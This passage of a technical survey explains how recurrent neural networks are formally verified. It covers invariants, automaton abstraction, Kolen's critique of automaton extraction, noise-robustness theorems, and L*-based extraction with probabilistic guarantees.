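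The experiments used the first 50 samples of each dataset. For each sample, Lin and Hong increased ε from 0.005 in steps of 0.001 until a POPQORN-style baseline first failed, then tried splitting at that ε. The table gives the number of these failures that splitting repaired. The inputs are the pen-stroke digits and CIFAR10 photographs, which the network reads in pieces. The baseline failed on all 50 samples in every setting shown except one.

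| Input | Steps | ReLU, 16 units | tanh, 16 units | ReLU, 64 units | tanh, 64 units |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| photographs | 8 | 24 of 43 | 35 | 32 | 30 |
| photographs | 32 | 18 | 16 | 12 | 4 |
| pen strokes | 30 | 20 | 30 | 10 | 9 |
| pen strokes | 45 | 5 | 16 | 3 | 6 |

A repaired sample may have gained only 0.001 in certified ε, so these figures are not success rates at a fixed ε and are not comparable with DeepPrism's. They do show that splitting helps less as sequences get longer. Five splits remove much of the error over 8 steps but a much smaller share over 45. On small LSTMs, the method repaired between 19 and 38 failures at 2 steps, depending on the number of units, and between 8 and 15 at 7 steps. Splitting always took longer than the baseline alone, and it added more time for tanh than for ReLU because the verifier must compute new lines in every branch.

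### Invariants instead of unrolling

A proof by invariant examines one application of r instead of T copies. For a safety requirement, it needs three facts about the invariant I:

1. I holds for the starting state h(0).
2. If I holds for h and x is an allowed input, I also holds for r(h, x).
3. No hidden state that satisfies I leads to a forbidden output.

The first two facts imply that the invariant I holds after any number of steps, and the third shows that I guarantees the property. An ordinary feed-forward verifier can check the second and third facts because each treats the hidden state h as another input, so the network involved has no memory.

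Jacoby and colleagues let the invariant I depend on the time t, which they add to the network as an extra input. Their example is again h(t) = ReLU(h(t−1) + x(t)), starting at 0, now with inputs between −3 and 3. They want to prove that the output stays below 16 for five steps. The invariant is that the stored value at the start of step t is at most 3(t − 1). This holds at t = 1, when the stored value is 0. If it holds at step t, the new value is at most 3(t − 1) + 3 = 3t, as the invariant requires at step t + 1. The output is therefore at most 15 at the fifth step.

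To find such a bound automatically, their tool RnnVerify assumes the form α(t − 1) and searches for α. If the verifier cannot prove the second fact, the bound is too tight and the tool increases α. If it proves the second but not the third, the bound is too loose and the tool decreases α. When a layer has several units, each bound depends on the others, so loosening one can invalidate the proof of another. In that case, the tool uses a MILP solver to find compatible values of α.

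The tests of RnnVerify used six speaker-recognition networks of about 220 neurons, most of them in layers without memory. The recurrent layers had only 2, 4 or 8 units each. The aim was to prove that shifting each input component by up to 0.01 at any step could not make the second most likely speaker overtake the first. RnnVerify proved this in 1,919 of 2,850 queries (67 per cent), with a median time of 5.4 seconds and a maximum of 95 minutes. The other 931 queries were undecided. RnnVerify took 2.5 seconds on the 180-step query that RNSVerify had failed to solve.

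These proofs still cover only a limited number of steps. Every query sets a maximum, between 2 and 20 in the main test, and a bound such as 3(t − 1) eventually passes any fixed limit. In the example this is unavoidable, because an input of 3 at every step pushes the output past 16 at the sixth step. In the speaker networks, the values typically did not grow much over time while the bounds did, and the tool generally proved fewer queries as the number of steps increased. A proof for every length needs an invariant that does not grow with t. Jacoby and colleagues point to work by Zhang and others that looks for invariants in the form of polytopes (sets with flat sides) by enlarging a set until another step adds nothing new.

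### Networks that control an agent

A network that controls a robot influences its own future inputs, since each action changes what the robot observes next. A verifier therefore has to analyse the network and its environment together. Hosseini, Lomuscio and Paoletti (2025), in *LTL Verification of Memoryful Neural Agents*, verify systems with one or more agents in an environment that may respond to the same action in several ways. They write requirements in linear temporal logic, which has operators for "always", "eventually" and "until". For example, they can require that an agent reach its target and then stay there.

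If the agents and the environment are piecewise linear, an algorithm can decide whether the system meets any requirement with a time limit. Requirements without a time limit are undecidable in general, so Hosseini and colleagues use three partial methods. The first unrolls the system for a fixed number of steps, the second searches for an inductive invariant, and the third searches for a lasso, a path that returns to an earlier state of both the agents and the environment. The system could repeat this loop forever, so a lasso that never reaches the target is a finite counterexample to "the agent eventually reaches its target".

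Hosseini and colleagues carry out the calculations either with linear bounds or with an exact mixed-integer linear programming (MILP) encoding. Linear bounds are fast, but because they are over-approximations, they cannot confirm that a violating path is real. The exact encoding can, and computing bounds beforehand simplifies it by determining whether many of the units are active. They report that their method was faster than earlier ones in every case, by up to a factor of ten, on standard test environments for reinforcement learning, in which agents learn by trial and error. Their guarantees require a model that covers everything the environment might do.

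Marzari and Marchesini address cases where no such model is available. Their obstacle example from the first section fixes what the agent currently sees, and the only hidden states that matter are the feasible ones, which some real history could have produced by the time the agent reached its position. No simple formula describes these states because they depend on the trained weights, the environment and the agent's earlier choices. A verifier that replaces them with a box includes combinations of values that no history produces, and may report collisions that could never happen.

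They also ask what share of the feasible hidden states leads to a violation, and prove that computing this volume exactly is #P-hard. This makes it at least as hard as counting the solutions of a logical formula, whereas NP-complete problems require only deciding whether a solution exists. The proof needs only a single step of the recurrent network. With the observation fixed, that step is a feed-forward network whose only input is the hidden state, and such a network can encode a formula so that the volume of violating inputs gives the number of solutions. The problem is therefore hard even if every hidden state is feasible.

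Their method, RNN-ProVe, estimates the share instead. While the agent trains, the method records which hidden states occur in which situations, then uses these records to train a classifier to predict whether a hidden state is feasible. It then draws hidden states at random, keeps those that the classifier accepts and counts how many lead to the forbidden action. A standard inequality gives the number of samples needed. With a classifier that is 99 per cent accurate, about 10,400 validation examples and as many accepted hidden states are enough for an error of at most 5 percentage points with 99.9 per cent confidence.

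The table shows results for agents that cross a grid while seeing only the neighbouring cells. The exact method uses linear bounds and the same learned classifier. The last column gives the share of violations among hidden states drawn without any classifier.

| Grid | Hidden units | Exact method | Time | RNN-ProVe, 99% confidence | Time | No classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 × 4 | 4 | 1.43% | 216 s | 1.42% ± 1.0 | 0.03 s | 23.87% |
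| 8 × 8 | 8 | 13.01% | 1,051 s | 13.37% ± 1.05 | 0.02 s | 21.24% |
| 16 × 16 | 12 | none after 45 min | | 0.79% ± 2.61 | 0.02 s | 4.94% |

On the smallest grid, Marzari and Marchesini could also determine feasibility exactly. This gave 1.44 per cent, so the classifier worked well there. Without the classifier, most of the apparent violations came from hidden states that never occur. The short times can hardly include training the classifier.

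The guarantee applies only to an estimated share, so it cannot prove that an agent never collides. The result for the largest grid is also compatible with no violations. Halving the error takes four times as many samples, which makes very rare violations impractical to measure. The theorem's error bound is also relative to the whole space of hidden states, whereas the table gives shares of the accepted ones. On the smallest grid the classifier accepted only about 13 per cent of the samples, so an error measured against the whole space can be about eight times larger as a share of the accepted states. Finally, the proof assumes that the classifier is as accurate on newly sampled hidden states as on the validation data. If training never led the agent into some situation, the classifier may reject hidden states that are feasible there, and the count will miss any violations among them.

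### Symbols and separate groups

Most of the robustness proofs described here cover small shifts of real-valued inputs over at most 45 steps, which suits sound and pen strokes better than text. For the film reviews, Lin and colleagues represent each word as a vector and let every component shift by up to ε. The small box around a word's vector may contain no other word's vector, so the proof might not cover replacing one word with another. A verifier that allows any symbol from a finite alphabet at each step has to cover much larger changes, and its intervals soon become wide, as in the one-unit example.

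The shape of the sets is also a problem. Intervals and polytopes are convex, so one that covers two separate groups of hidden states also covers the points between them. Splitting into cases can separate the groups, but each split applies to one unit at one step, so a proof for words of every length would need infinitely many splits. Such a proof can instead treat each group as its own set and show which group each symbol leads to from each group. A finite list of groups and the moves between them is a finite automaton.

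## When a finite automaton can stand in for the network

An abstraction function α sorts hidden states into finitely many groups. In the one-unit network, for example, it could put every h from −1 to −0.99 into a group called Low and every h from 0.99 to 1 into a group called High. An automaton with one state per group gives exactly the network's answers if any two hidden states h and h′ in the same group satisfy two conditions:

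α(r(h, x)) = α(r(h′, x)) for every symbol x,  and  o(h) = o(h′).

Each symbol must take all members of a group into a single group, and all members must give the same output. *DTRNN based on sigmoid units* (2002), part of an online book on recurrent networks, adds that the groups must not overlap and that one of them must contain the starting vector h(0). The groups need not cover the whole range of hidden states, because a network that meets these conditions never leaves the groups.

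The automaton starts in the group that contains h(0), and its transition function δ gives the group that each symbol leads to. Every symbol moves the automaton and the network's hidden state into the same group, so the hidden state lies in the automaton's current group after every word. The groups together form an invariant like those that Jacoby and colleagues search for, except that this one may consist of separate pieces.

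As with any invariant, checking single steps is enough, and there are k × m of them for k groups and m symbols.

### The one-unit network, proved for every length

The network computes h(t) = tanh(3h(t−1) + 6x(t)), starting from h(0) = −1, and accepts when h is positive. Because tanh is increasing, the endpoints of each group map to the endpoints of its image. The table lists all four transitions.

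| Group | Symbol | 3h + 6x | New h | Next group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0 | −3 to −2.97 | −0.99505 to −0.99475 | Low |
| Low | 1 | 3 to 3.03 | 0.99505 to 0.99534 | High |
| High | 0 | 2.97 to 3 | 0.99475 to 0.99505 | High |
| High | 1 | 8.97 to 9 | about 0.99999997 | High |

Each image lies inside a single group. The starting value −1 is in Low. The network always rejects in Low and always accepts in High. The result is the two-state automaton from the first section, so the network accepts exactly the words that contain a 1, whatever their length.

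The proof also holds with the rounding errors of 32-bit arithmetic, provided the computer's tanh never returns a value below −1 or above 1. Those errors are around a millionth or less, while the images stay at least 0.0047 away from the inner edges of the groups, at −0.99 and 0.99.

*DTRNN based on sigmoid units* also allows a symbol to stand for a region of inputs instead of one vector. Here every 0 could be any number from −0.05 to 0.05 and every 1 any number from 0.95 to 1.05. The transition with the least margin is then a 0 read in High, where the weighted sum can fall to 2.67 and h to 0.9905, which is still inside the group. The proof therefore guarantees robustness for sequences of any length, whereas those in the previous section covered at most 45 steps.

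In a larger network, the verifiers of the previous section may be able to check each entry in such a table, because each entry concerns a single step. The main difficulty is finding groups that work.

### When a group splits

Suppose somebody wrongly divides the range into [−1, −0.5] and (−0.5, 1]. The second group, Rest, contains both accepting and rejecting hidden states. Reading a 0 in Rest gives values from −0.905 to 0.995, which lie in both groups, so δ(Rest, 0) has no single value.

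A nondeterministic finite automaton can have several possible next states for the same symbol, and it accepts a word if at least one path through its states ends in an accepting one. Here, its states are groups of the network's hidden states, which together must cover every hidden state the network can reach. An arrow runs from one group to another whenever some member of the first moves into the second, and a group is accepting whenever some member accepts. The network's own run is always one of the automaton's paths, so the automaton over-approximates the network, accepting every word the network accepts and possibly others.

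*Representing Formal Languages* (Michalenko, Shah and colleagues, 2019) describes the same effect for merging the states of a finite automaton. Merging can only enlarge the set of accepted words, and if it continues until one accepting state is left, the automaton accepts every word.

With the badly placed boundary, a word of 0s keeps the automaton in [−1, −0.5], where every member rejects, which proves that the network rejects all such words. But the automaton cannot show that the network accepts 10, because one path enters Rest on the 1 and returns to [−1, −0.5] on the 0. The network never takes that path, since only members of Rest below about −0.18 return on a 0 and the network never reaches them. Splitting Rest at 0 removes the false path and makes the reachable part of the automaton exact again.

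### What a proof about the surrogate is worth

Model checking automatically and exhaustively checks a finite-state model against a formal requirement. When the model is a surrogate automaton, which stands in for the network, the result is certain for the automaton. How much of the result holds for the network depends on how the two are related.

| Surrogate | Relation to the network | What carries over | What does not |
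|---|---|---|---|
| exact | same output on every word | every statement about outputs | |
| over-approximating | the network's run is always among its paths | any rule that all its paths obey | violations, and claims that some word is accepted |
| statistically close | same output on most sampled words | estimated error rates for words drawn in the same way | any claim about all words |

An over-approximation suits the requirement that Khmelnitsky and colleagues prefer, which is that a reference automaton accept every word the network accepts. If the reference automaton accepts everything the surrogate accepts, it also accepts everything the network accepts. With any surrogate, a suspected violation is easy to check by running the network on the offending word.

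Most automata extracted from trained networks are only statistically close to those networks. In *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples*, Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2017) divide the hidden states into groups but determine each group's output and transitions from a single sampled hidden state. They compare the resulting automaton with one that a learning algorithm proposes, and note that agreement between the two does not guarantee that either is equivalent to the network.

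Michalenko and colleagues measure closeness with two scores. They look for a decoder f that maps the network's hidden states to the states of the smallest automaton for the language. Decoding accuracy is the share of steps at which f names the state that the automaton is actually in. For transitional accuracy, they compare two ways of taking a step, which agree when

f(r(h, x)) = δ(f(h), x).

This measures the first abstraction condition on a sample. If the condition held at every reachable hidden state and the outputs also matched, the automaton would be exact. Even with a score of 99 per cent, only about 37 per cent of 100-symbol words would be processed without an error if the errors were independent. Some errors may not affect the final output, but the score alone doesn't show how many.

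### Kolen's objection

In *Fool's Gold* (1994), Kolen argued that methods for extracting automata from recurrent networks can find finite machines that are not there. He starts from automata theory, where two states are the same only if they give the same outputs for all possible future inputs. Extraction methods usually group hidden states by how close together they are instead. This discards a hidden state's exact position within its group, which may determine a later output.

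Small differences between a network's states can grow. Kolen ran a network of three tanh units that receives no input and outputs A when its first unit is negative and B otherwise. He started it from a thousand points inside a ball of radius 0.01. After one step all of them gave B, and after ten steps all of them gave A. By the seventeenth step some gave A and others B, and by the fiftieth they had spread over the whole region in which the network moves.

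Smaller groups only delay this. One of Kolen's simpler examples doubles a number between 0 and 1 and drops the whole-number part. A group 0.001 wide covers the whole range after ten steps, and one a millionth wide does so after twenty. To an observer who sees only the groups, the system seems to move at random to one of several next states, although it is deterministic. Kolen adds that it is very difficult, and probably intractable, to distinguish a nondeterministic system with few states from a deterministic one with many.

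Kolen's last premise is that the automaton depends on the observer. A point moves round a circle at a constant speed, and an observer notes at regular intervals whether it is in the right half (r) or the left half (l). The record is a run of r's, then a run of l's whose length differs by at most one, and so on. Kolen pools such pairs of runs from points with many different speeds. The resulting language is context-free but not regular, because the number of l's depends on the number of r's, which has no limit. If the observer divides the circle into three regions, the language is no longer context-free. The motion is the same in both cases, so Kolen concludes that whether a system counts as a finite automaton depends on the researcher's bias.

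This last argument is the least troubling for verification. The unlimited runs come from pooling many speeds, since one point at one speed produces at most three different pairs of runs. More importantly, a requirement on a network already fixes the input symbols and the outputs, so the observer can choose only the groups. Any grouping that meets the abstraction conditions gives an automaton that accepts exactly the words the network accepts. A finer grouping may produce more states, but merging the equivalent ones leads to the same smallest automaton.

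Growing differences are an obstacle only if they move members of one group into different groups. A network could contain a chaotic unit that never affects the output or the other units, and the conditions would still hold for groups defined without regard to that unit. In the one-unit network, differences within each group shrink at every step. If differences do split a group in this way, some entry in the table of transitions fails, and so does the proof. Checking whole groups therefore cannot produce the illusions that Kolen describes, but building an automaton from samples can, because the sampled members of a group may all behave alike while others do not.

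### Groups that exist but leave no margin

In *Finite State Machines and Recurrent Neural Networks*, Tiňo, Horne and colleagues (1995) start from the same definition of a state but reach a more favourable conclusion. They group all hidden states that give the same outputs for every future word. If a network exactly mimics a finite machine with no redundant states, the groups it can reach form a machine identical to that one except for the names of its states. Every such network therefore has a grouping that loses nothing relevant, though this grouping may be useless in practice.

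A variant of the one-unit network shows why. It has a weaker connection from each step to the next:

h(t) = tanh(0.4h(t−1) + 6x(t)),  h(0) = −1.

The groups [−1, 0] and (0, 1] meet the abstraction conditions because a 0 never changes the sign of h and a 1 always makes h positive. In exact arithmetic, this network also accepts all words that contain a 1 and no others. After a 1, however, each 0 multiplies h by roughly 0.4. Fifteen 0s reduce h to about a millionth, so a disturbance of a few millionths can then change the answer. In 32-bit arithmetic, h becomes exactly 0 after roughly a hundred 0s, and the network wrongly rejects the word.

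The weakness is at the edge between the groups, because 0 belongs to the rejecting group while every positive number, however small, belongs to the accepting one. Tiňo and colleagues note more generally that if a group of equivalent hidden states is not open, meaning that some member lies on its edge, an arbitrarily small disturbance of that member can make the network fail.

Extracting an automaton from words of up to 20 symbols would probably produce the correct two-state machine here. That automaton would describe the language correctly at every length, but not the network as it runs on a computer. Tiňo and colleagues discuss trained networks that do well on short words and badly on long ones, even though the correct machine can be extracted from them. In these networks, regions of hidden states act as the machine's states at first but gradually stop doing so as the same symbol repeats.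 This supports Kolen's suspicion better than his rotating point does.

### What robust computation requires

Casey (1996), in *The Dynamics of Discrete-Time Computation*, studied networks that cannot fail in this way. His theorem assumes that the network performs the finite-state computation correctly even if the result of each step is off by any amount below some fixed ε, as rounding might cause. It also assumes that the hidden states that count as "accept" form a closed set, one that includes its boundary, and that those that count as "reject" do too.

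Under these conditions, the network's hidden states must fall into disjoint closed sets, each with a nonempty interior, that correspond to the states of the smallest automaton for the task. A loop in the automaton, where a symbol leads from a state back to itself, requires an attractor in the network, a set that nearby hidden states approach as that symbol repeats. In the one-unit network with weight 3, repeated 0s in High move h towards 0.9949. Tiňo and colleagues saw similar behaviour in small trained networks, where loops appeared as attracting points and a cycle of five states as an attracting orbit that repeats every five steps.

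Casey's theorem also counters Kolen's claim that no partition is ever fine enough. One early extraction method divides the space of hidden states into equal cubes. According to Tiňo and colleagues, Casey proved that under his assumptions finitely many cubes are always enough to separate the groups.

The one-unit network with weight 3 tolerates noise of up to 0.43 at every step, because the groups [−1.43, −0.38] and [0.38, 1.43] still meet the abstraction conditions when every new value may shift by that much. A steady push of 0.44 towards 0 eventually changes the answer after a 1. The network with weight 0.4 does not tolerate noise of any fixed size, however small, so Casey's theorem does not apply to it.

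A counting argument shows why noise of a fixed size leaves only finitely many states. For n tanh units, suppose that noise can shift each component by up to ε, at the start as well as after every symbol. Each word then leads to a whole box of possible hidden states with sides of length 2ε. If some continuation makes one word acceptable and another unacceptable, their boxes cannot overlap, because from a shared hidden state the network could give either answer. All the boxes must fit between −1 − ε and 1 + ε in every direction, so there is room for at most

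(1 + 1/ε)ⁿ

of them. With one unit and ε = 0.43, this allows three states, and the network uses two. With 100 units and ε = 0.1, it allows about 10¹⁰⁴. Robustness guarantees that a finite automaton exists, but it does not guarantee that anyone can write it down.

Casey had also concluded that noisy networks of this kind can recognise only regular languages, but his first proof was wrong. Maass and Orponen, in *On the Effect of Analog Noise in Discrete-Time Analog Computations*, found two faults. The proof assumed that a closed and bounded set can contain only finitely many disjoint sets with nonempty interiors, but the interval from 0 to 1 contains infinitely many, such as [1/3, 1/2], [1/5, 1/4], [1/7, 1/6] and so on. It also borrowed from a proof that already assumed a regular language. In *Correction to Proof That Recurrent Neural Networks Can Robustly Recognize Only Regular Languages*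 (1998), Casey acknowledged that the proof was incorrect and gave a new one. The conclusion still holds. The intervals in the counterexample become arbitrarily narrow, which noise of a fixed size does not allow.

### Random noise

Many kinds of noise have no upper limit. Gaussian noise, for example, can produce any hidden state after any word, so no network can be right every time. Maass and Orponen therefore require only that the network accept each word in the language with probability at least 1/2 + ρ and every other word with probability at most 1/2 − ρ, for some fixed ρ above 0.

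They prove that the language must then be regular, however small the noise, if three conditions hold:

1. The possible hidden states form a bounded set.
2. The noise has a probability density, so it spreads each hidden state over a continuous range instead of moving it to a few fixed points.
3. That density is piecewise uniformly continuous. The set of hidden states divides into finitely many pieces, and within each piece nearby destinations have nearly equal density, with a limit on the difference that does not depend on where the noise started.

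The proof also gives an upper limit on the number of automaton states, which depends on the dimension and diameter of the set of hidden states, the shape of the noise and ρ. Noise does not reduce the power of networks any further, because for every regular language there is a recurrent network and a noise level η > 0 such that the network classifies every string correctly if the noise moves no component by more than η.

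Siegelmann and Sontag simulated Turing machines with a stack stored as a base-4 number, which noise can corrupt. Removing a symbol multiplies the stored number, including its error, by 4. After four removals, an error of 0.001 exceeds 0.25, the gap between the ranges for the two possible top symbols, so the network can no longer reliably read the next symbol.

The theorem does not cover every recurrent network. ReLU units and the cell state of an LSTM can grow without limit in exact arithmetic, so their hidden states need not form a bounded set. Noise also makes a counter in such a network drift, but slowly. If the noise is at most 0.001 per step, the count cannot be off by half a unit before step 500. Rounding on a digital computer doesn't fit the second condition either, because it moves a number to one particular neighbour, and Casey's bounded disturbances describe it better.

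### What remains of the objection

*Stable Encoding of Finite-State Machines* cites Casey's theorem against Kolen's criticism that an extracted automaton may not reflect the network's actual computation. The theorem shows that the criticism cannot hold for every network. But both Casey's result and that of Maass and Orponen assume that the network already handles words of every length correctly despite noise, either always or with a fixed probability margin. A verifier is supposed to establish roughly this, so using either theorem to justify an automaton extracted from an unverified network would be circular. Kolen's three-unit network doesn't contradict either theorem, because it does not compute robustly as a finite machine.

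Kolen's objection still applies to automata checked only on samples. An automaton can score well on test words even if its network is like the one with weight 0.4, whose groups fade as the word gets longer. Checking whole groups removes this doubt, but it requires finding groups that pass, which is easier when the network keeps its hidden states well away from the boundaries. Kolen accepts extraction for one purpose, designing a finite automaton. An engineer who trains a network only for that can discard it afterwards, and then its actual dynamics may not matter. For regular tasks, keeping only the automaton is often the simplest solution, since it can be checked exhaustively and runs on less hardware than the network.

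## Extracting an automaton and checking it

A trained network does not come with a list of groups that meet the abstraction conditions. Most researchers therefore run the network on chosen words, infer a surrogate automaton from the results and check the requirement on that automaton.

### Angluin's L* algorithm

Many of these methods use L*, an algorithm that Dana Angluin published in 1987. It finds the smallest DFA for an unknown regular language by asking a teacher two kinds of questions. A membership query asks whether a given word belongs to the language. An equivalence query asks whether a proposed automaton accepts exactly the words in the language. If not, the teacher must supply a counterexample, a word that the automaton classifies incorrectly.

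L* records the membership answers in a table. Each row belongs to a word and each column to an ending, and each cell shows whether the word followed by the ending is in the language. Two words with different rows must lead to different states, because at least one ending gives a word in the language when added to one but not the other.

To learn the language of all words over {0, 1} that contain a 1, L* starts with a table whose only row is the empty word and whose only column is the empty ending. It then queries the one-symbol extensions 0 and 1. The row for 1 differs from the row for the empty word, so L* makes 1 a second state and queries 10 and 11.

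| Word | In the language? | State |
|---|---|---|
| (empty) | no | A |
| 1 | yes | B |
| 0 | no | A |
| 10 | yes | B |
| 11 | yes | B |

Every extension now matches the row of an existing state, so L* can determine the transitions. In state A, a 0 leads back to A and a 1 leads to B. In state B, both symbols lead back to B. After five membership queries, L* proposes this automaton, and the teacher confirms it.

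L* needs a counterexample when its first table has fewer different rows than the language has states. For example, the language of 10 repeated any number of times contains the empty word but not 0, 1, 00 or 01. The first table has only two different rows, so L* proposes an automaton that accepts only the empty word. The teacher returns the counterexample 10. L* adds its last symbol, 0, as a new ending, which separates the word 1 (10 is in the language) from the word 0 (00 is not). The row for 1 now gives the missing third state, and the next proposal is correct.

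### The query a network cannot answer

When a recurrent network is the teacher, membership queries are easy to answer by running the network once on the word. Answering an equivalence query means deciding whether the network and a DFA accept the same words, which is the verification problem. This problem is undecidable for networks with exact arithmetic and usually far too large to solve for networks on real computers. Extraction methods therefore replace the equivalence query with a search for words on which the automaton and the network disagree.

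A single run of the network can confirm a disagreement with the automaton or a violated requirement, but not the absence of violations, which is a claim about all words. An automaton without violations shows only that the network has none among the words on which the two agree.

The one-unit network with weight 0.4 from the previous section illustrates the difficulty. It wrongly rejects a 1 followed by roughly a hundred 0s. L* would propose the two-state automaton after five membership queries. If a sampler chooses 0 and 1 equally often and has a 10 per cent chance of stopping before each letter, its chance of drawing a word that ends with a 1 and that many 0s is about 2 in 10³⁵.

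L* may also never finish if the network's language is not regular, because a new counterexample always exists, so most tools limit the time or the number of states. Muškardin, Tappler and Aichernig (2023) compare L* with another learning algorithm, KV, which needs n rounds to learn an automaton with n states. L* usually needs fewer rounds, but KV's small steps make it easier to stop early when the behaviour does not fit any finite automaton.

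### Dividing the hidden space on demand

Weiss and colleagues use the hidden states to look for disagreements. They keep two candidate automata, one from L* and one from dividing the hidden space into groups. If the two differ, at least one of them does not match the network.

The division begins with a single group containing every hidden state. The method then explores the network and the proposed automaton side by side, starting from the empty word and adding one symbol at a time. As it does so, it records which automaton state goes with which group. If the network and the automaton give different outputs on a word, that word is a counterexample for L*.

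A subtler conflict arises when two words lead to the same group of hidden states but to different automaton states. L* proposes only automata without redundant states, so some ending, added to both words, makes the automaton accept one and reject the other. The method runs the network on both extended words. If the network and the automaton classify either one differently, L* gets that word as a counterexample. Otherwise, the network also accepts one and rejects the other, so the method splits the group.

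In the one-unit network with weight 3, the empty word and the word 1 both start in the single group, but the two-state automaton puts them in different states. The empty ending distinguishes these states, and the network does reject the empty word and accept 1, so the method separates their hidden states, −1 and 0.9951. It then follows each symbol from each group, finds no other conflict, and accepts the automaton. The method checks these four transitions from only one hidden state in each group, while the proof in the previous section checked them from every hidden state.

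To split a group, Weiss and colleagues train a support vector machine, a classifier that places a boundary, which in their case can be curved, as far as possible from the examples on both sides. Each split adds exactly one group, except the first, which cuts the space along up to ten dimensions at once because a very coarse division might agree too easily with a very small automaton. In an extended version (2024), they describe the method in terms of abstract interpretation, a general technique for analysing programs through sets of states instead of single ones.

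The method recovered the correct automaton for all seven Tomita languages in under two seconds each, from GRUs with two layers of 100 units. Weiss and colleagues also trained 54 networks on random regular languages whose smallest automata had 5 or 10 states. For 36 of these networks, extraction ended within 30 seconds with an automaton for exactly the training language. For one network, extraction ended too early, with a two-state automaton that matched the network poorly, so agreement between the two candidates can be misleading in practice as well as in theory.

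The method is probably most useful for finding errors. The table shows three networks that had reached 100 per cent accuracy on at least 20,000 training words and 2,000 test words. The last column shows how long the search took to find the counterexample.

| Task | Word the network wrongly accepts | Search time |
|---|---|---|
| simple email addresses | 25.net | 1.6 s |
| lists in the JSON data format | [[,] | 7.1 s |
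| the digits 1 to 5 in order, with letters in between | aca11 | 85.4 s |

In the digits task, L* proposed the correct automaton for the intended language after 9.5 seconds. A weaker search might have accepted it, and any requirement the automaton met would then have appeared to hold for the network, which wrongly accepts aca11. After 400 seconds, the proposed automaton had 118 states, although the intended language needs only seven, and the search was still finding errors. The extra states reflect complexity in the network's behaviour, because L* adds a state only when runs of the network require it.

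Random sampling did much worse than the search through hidden states on networks trained to recognise correctly nested brackets among 26 letters. These networks accept so few words that an automaton can classify almost every random word correctly without handling deep nesting. Over 400 seconds, the search found counterexamples that raised the automaton's nesting depth to 8 for both a GRU and an LSTM. Sampling up to 1,000 words of each length reached depths of 2 and 3.

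Even if the search finds no further conflict, a "verified" verdict on the automaton gives no guarantee for the network, not even an error rate. Wickramasinghe, Howe and Daviaud also use L* but divide the hidden space with hyperplanes, which are flat boundaries. A verdict on their automaton gives no guarantee for the network either, but flat boundaries might make a proof easier to attempt, because verifiers that work directly on the network can handle sets with flat sides.

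### Sampling with a guarantee

*Property Checking with Interpretable Error Characterization for Recurrent Neural Networks* (Mayr, Yovine and Visca, 2021) uses a version of L* that replaces the equivalence query with random sampling and whose result is probably approximately correct (PAC). This means that, with confidence of at least 1 − δ, the automaton and the network disagree on at most a fraction ε of the words drawn from a chosen sampler.

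The required sample size follows from a short calculation. Suppose a proposed automaton disagrees with the network on more than a share ε of the sampler's words. The probability that m independent draws all miss these disagreements is less than (1 − ε)ᵐ, which is at most e^(−εm). L* may propose many automata, and each one is another chance for a bad automaton to pass. The method therefore allows the i-th proposal a risk of only δ/2ⁱ, so that the risks δ/2, δ/4, δ/8 and so on never add up to more than δ. Setting e^(−εm) equal to δ/2ⁱ gives

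mᵢ = (1/ε) × (i ln 2 + ln(1/δ)).

For ε = δ = 0.005 and the third proposal, this is 200 × (2.079 + 5.298), or about 1,476 words. If the network and the automaton agree on all of them, the automaton passes.

The test in the first section needed about 26,500 words for an error rate of 1 per cent and 99 per cent confidence. With the same settings, this formula requires 530 for the first proposal. The larger number comes from a general inequality for estimating an error rate, which holds however many errors occur. An equivalence test stops at the first disagreement, so its guarantee only has to cover samples with no disagreements.

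If the automaton passes and satisfies the requirement, any word that violates the requirement but is accepted by the network must be one on which the network and the automaton disagree. With confidence 1 − δ, such words therefore make up at most a share ε of the sampler's output. A smaller ε requires proportionately more words. For ε = 0.00005, the third proposal needs 147,556 words, and no finite sample can bring ε down to 0.

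The guarantee also weakens if L* reaches its limit on the number of states before an automaton passes. Mayr and colleagues derive a larger error bound for this case, based on the number of disagreements in the last sample. They trained one network on words with two types of nested brackets and tried to extract an automaton with ε = 0.00005. The average bound was 0.16, so on average the guarantee allowed the automaton to be wrong on up to 16 per cent of the words.

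### Learning only the violations

Extracting an automaton for the whole network can waste much of the effort on behaviour irrelevant to the requirement. It can also produce false alarms. Mayr and colleagues trained a network on 200,000 action sequences from a model of a car's cruise control, and it reached 99.91 per cent accuracy on test data. The requirement was that the driver may brake only after accelerating, and only once before accelerating again. In two series of five extractions, five automata violated this rule. The network rejected every forbidden sequence that the model checker found in them. Mayr and colleagues then drew two million sequences for each of the five automata and found none that violated the rule and was accepted by both the network and the automaton.

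Their alternative is to learn an automaton for the violations alone, the set of words that the network accepts and the requirement forbids. To answer a membership query, the method runs the network on the word and checks the word against the requirement. This works even if the requirement is not regular, as long as a program can check individual words against it. Any word that gets a positive answer is a real violation. If no query or sample produces one, L* builds an automaton that rejects every word, and the equivalence test shows, with the stated confidence, that a word drawn by the sampler is a violation with probability at most ε.

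For the cruise control, every run of this method ended with the empty automaton. With the strictest settings, ε = 0.0001 and δ = 0.01, a run took half a second on average. Extraction with those settings never finished within its 200-second limit.

A nonempty result describes how the network fails. Mayr and colleagues trained another network on sequences from an online shop, into which they had mixed forbidden behaviour. One rule was that customers cannot make a purchase with an empty shopping cart. With the loosest settings, the method found its first violation after about four seconds on average and took almost three minutes to complete the automaton. One automaton showed that the rule could fail whenever a customer had opened a session and looked at the list of products. An engineer can learn more from this than from a single bad sequence.

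The guarantee allows errors in practice too. The network for two types of brackets had an accuracy of 99.646 per cent on validation data, so it made some mistakes. Mayr and colleagues checked it against the correct grammar five times for each setting and report only one check that found a violation, although at least three of the five finished within the time limit.

### Letting the requirement guide the search

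Khmelnitsky, Neider and colleagues (2022), in *Analysis of recurrent neural networks via property-directed verification of surrogate models*, keep an automaton H for the network but check the requirement from the start. The requirement is a reference automaton A that should accept every word the network accepts. Each time L* proposes an automaton H, the method proceeds as follows:

1. A model checker looks for a word that H accepts and A rejects.
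2. If such a word exists, the method runs the network on it. If the network accepts the word, the violation is real and the search ends. If the network rejects it, H is wrong, and L* uses the word to correct it.
3. If no such word exists, the method samples words and looks for one that the network accepts and H rejects. L* uses any such word to correct H. If the sample contains none, the method reports that the network satisfies the requirement.

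For a positive verdict, the algorithm only needs to check that H accepts the words the network accepts, because any remaining violation must be a word that the network accepts and H rejects. The last step checks this by sampling, so "verified" means that, with a chosen level of confidence, the probability that a sampled word is a violation is below ε. Khmelnitsky and colleagues also note that the algorithm may never finish.

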